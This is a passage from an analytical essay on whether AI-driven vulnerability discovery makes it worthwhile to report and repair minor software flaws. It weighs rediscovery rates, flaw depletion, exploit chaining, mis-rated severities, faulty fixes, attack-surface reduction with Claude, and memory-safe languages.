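If the researcher reports the flaw, the maintainers publish a fix. Attackers learn about the flaw from the fix, which 100 companies still haven't installed. Publishing it therefore exposes those 100 companies that year, instead of an average of 57.

Now suppose that attackers and defenders share similar AI tools, and the chance of rediscovery rises to 50%. Keeping quiet exposes an average of 500 companies, while publishing still exposes 100:

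| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw within a year | Companies exposed if nobody reports it | Companies exposed if a fix is published |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 57 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 |

The two choices are equal when the chance of rediscovery matches the share of companies without the fix, here 10%. Faster updating therefore lowers the chance of rediscovery above which a repair is worthwhile. In older research that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of the vulnerable machines had the fix after 27 days when programs updated silently, compared with 41 days when people updated them by hand.

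The example assumes that attackers use every flaw they know about. If they used only 1.4% of them, all four numbers would fall to 1.4% of their size. At 50% rediscovery, the repair would then spare an average of 5.6 companies from attack instead of 400. Publishing would still be the better choice, but the maintainers could reasonably ask whether the repair was worth their afternoon, and the 900 companies that installed it could ask whether it was worth installing.

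The example also assumes that whoever rediscovers the flaw is an attacker. If half of them are defenders who report it, keeping quiet exposes 250 companies at the higher rate, and publishing is still better. Looking further ahead favours repair even at the old rate, since the chance that someone rediscovers the flaw within ten years is:

1 − 0.943^10 ≈ 44%

By then nearly all of the 100 slow companies would have updated, unless they had stopped using the program.

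A rate of 50% is only an illustration, but duplicate reports about the Linux kernel and PHP show that rediscovery has become more common in popular code. Far more people are also looking for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 credited finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no earlier credit. In a program that hardly anyone scans, rediscovery may still be as rare as it was in 2017.

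A flaw's age used to be reassuring, because a mistake that nobody had noticed in 18 years seemed unlikely to be noticed in the next. If 5.7% of the remaining flaws are found each year, about 35% last 18 years. If 50% are found each year, only one in 262,144 lasts that long. Old flaws like the one in EDK II survived at the lower rate, so their age is little guide to how long they would last at the higher one.

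### Does the supply run down?

Rescorla's other condition is that repairs noticeably deplete the supply of vulnerabilities. Repairing ten vulnerabilities halves the number left for an attacker to find in a program that contains 20, but barely changes it in one that contains 2,000. Lbath and colleagues cite Rescorla's paper as finding no clear depletion in mature software.

Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or wine?* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit their code for security. Over seven and a half years, people reported fewer of the flaws that had been there from the start, so the old code was getting safer. But it happened slowly. Half of those flaws lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began, and developers kept adding new code with new mistakes.

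AI scanners could speed this up because they get through old code much faster than people do. Talos expects the surge in disclosures to level off once AI has worked through existing code. In October 2026 there was no sign of that. Monthly new CVE entries had grown from 4,302 in January to 16,949, and Lbath and colleagues did not see flaws running out in the code whose age they could determine. They also describe a scenario, based partly on what happened after people introduced fuzzing and audits, in which the number of AI findings peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months.

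Defenders can benefit without removing every flaw. If attackers use much the same tools, it helps to remove the flaws those tools can find. But in curl, Aisle found more flaws after other scanners had stopped finding any. An attacker with a different tool or a newer model may likewise find flaws that earlier scans missed. Defenders therefore have to keep finding and fixing flaws as tools improve and developers add code.

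A project therefore gains more from one thorough scan with good follow-up than from occasional reports by strangers. Repairing one minor flaw out of an unknown number changes an attacker's chances very little, but repairing nearly all of the flaws that current tools can find in one component may force the attacker to look elsewhere, which was Rescorla's second condition.

### Flaws in combination

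Severity scores usually rate each flaw alone, but attackers can combine several. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) documents five such attack chains, which the company built with an unreleased model to test widely used software. In one, a single click by a victim using Apple's Safari browser set off the chain. Because browsers run web pages in a sandbox, such an attack generally needs two flaws, and a defender can stop it by repairing either one.

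A flaw that does little by itself may still matter. A mistake that reveals a few bytes of a program's memory may get a low severity score, yet those bytes could let an attacker reliably exploit a second, more dangerous flaw. The serious flaw in curl was hard to exploit partly because attackers wouldn't know how the victim's memory was arranged.

Chaining is a weaker reason to repair every minor flaw. Anthropic describes the vulnerabilities its model found as critical, so the five chains are not evidence that an attacker can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Most minor flaws also don't fit into any chain. A crash in Minithumb that ends the program, for example, gives an attacker nothing to build on. And where a program has many similar flaws, an attacker can replace a repaired one with another. The risk of chaining makes repairs most worthwhile in code that attackers must get through,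 such as a sandbox, and in programs with few similar flaws left.

### Wrong ratings and faulty fixes

Some low-rated flaws are more dangerous than their ratings suggest, and attackers don't target only the highest-rated ones. In one week of September 2026, decoys that supply data to the Zero Day Clock recorded attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw with a medium CVSS score of 6.1. That same week, attackers were still trying to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, presumably because some owners had never installed the fixes.

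A project can guard against wrong ratings by repairing every minor finding or by having a specialist check them all first. As a rough example, suppose a project has 1,000 findings rated minor, ten of which are really serious. If each repair takes five hours from first reading to release, repairing everything takes 5,000 hours, or 500 for each serious flaw. If a specialist can judge each finding in half an hour, checking all 1,000 takes 500 hours and repairing the ten takes another 50, or 55 hours for each serious flaw. Checking first therefore takes much less time, provided that the specialist identifies the serious flaws. Most of the saving disappears where judging a flaw takes hours, as it often does at curl.

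The error rate matters just as much. If only one of the 1,000 flaws is serious, even the quick check takes about 505 hours to produce that single result. The team would probably do better to spend that time on flaws already confirmed as serious. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for findings that AI tools label minor, because outside reviewers mostly check the ones that look severe.

Repairs also carry risks. In one study, about 7% of the fixes left part of the flaw in place. Lbath and colleagues cite another study in which projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the libraries they used, and 3% of the updates broke the build, so the program no longer compiled. A randomly chosen published flaw is less likely to be attacked (1.4%) than such an update is to break the build (3%).

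The two percentages measure different degrees of harm. Programmers notice a broken build within minutes and undo the update, while a successful attack on a hospital may stop its work for weeks. The comparison is still useful for trivial flaws. If a flaw only causes a crash that makes one user restart, even a small chance that an urgent fix will break other people's programs may outweigh its benefit. Putting the fix into the next planned release, after the usual tests, avoids most of that risk, and the delay does little harm.

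### Removing code instead of repairing it

Defenders have to find each flaw before they can repair it. It can be easier to keep outsiders from reaching the faulty code. Shrinking the part of a program that outsiders can reach, called its attack surface, also protects users from flaws that nobody has found yet.

Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that repairing one vulnerability after another "scales poorly", since defenders learn nothing about the remaining flaws from even a critical fix. At Anthropic, he used Claude to map which parts of a program's code strangers can reach and which of those parts a particular user needs. The owner can then remove the unneeded parts or put them behind a login. The unknown flaws remain in the code but become less severe because they are harder to reach.

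Rohlf tried this on 25 open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 affected a security control, and flagged 493 issues. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all eleven services that require a login let outsiders reach some code before logging in. Claude counted 93 places where this was unnecessary.

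Many of the other issues were conflicts between settings. In 162 cases, a program accepted a risky combination without a warning, and in 94 of those the combination switched off a security control. In one conflict, which had existed for 21 years, an administrator could set a server to accept only clients with a valid certificate, then use a second setting that was supposed to delay the check. The second setting cancelled the check instead, so the server accepted anyone. The program ran as written, without crashing, so a fuzzer looking for crashes would not have flagged the conflict.

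*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the results also led to changes in OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to distant computers. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic removed a fifth of the OpenSSH code that strangers can reach before they log in. That figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, but independent researchers had a similar result in 2013 without AI. They built versions of the Linux kernel with only the functions a given machine needed, which shrank the attack surface by 50 to 85%.

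Maintainers still have to consider each AI report under Rohlf's method, and the 493 issues come to about 20 per project. Some are easy to handle, such as when a program can warn about conflicting settings. Others depend on who still uses a feature, which maintainers often don't know, and removing the feature can annoy more people than the flaw would have harmed.

Even so, the work can make many later reports unnecessary. Minithumb's volunteers could turn the obsolete format off by default and let the few photo programs that need it turn it on. As with FFmpeg's SMUSH decoder, this would also guard against undiscovered flaws in the same code, though people with old pictures might have to change a setting to see their previews.

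When code has to stay reachable, programmers can write it in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most errors like the one in Minithumb, where a program reads past the end of its data. Lbath and colleagues consider this the best-supported defence of the 15 they graded. As Android's developers wrote more of their new code in such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. The evidence is mostly about new code, however. AI has so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust, and FFmpeg, curl and the Linux kernel are far larger.
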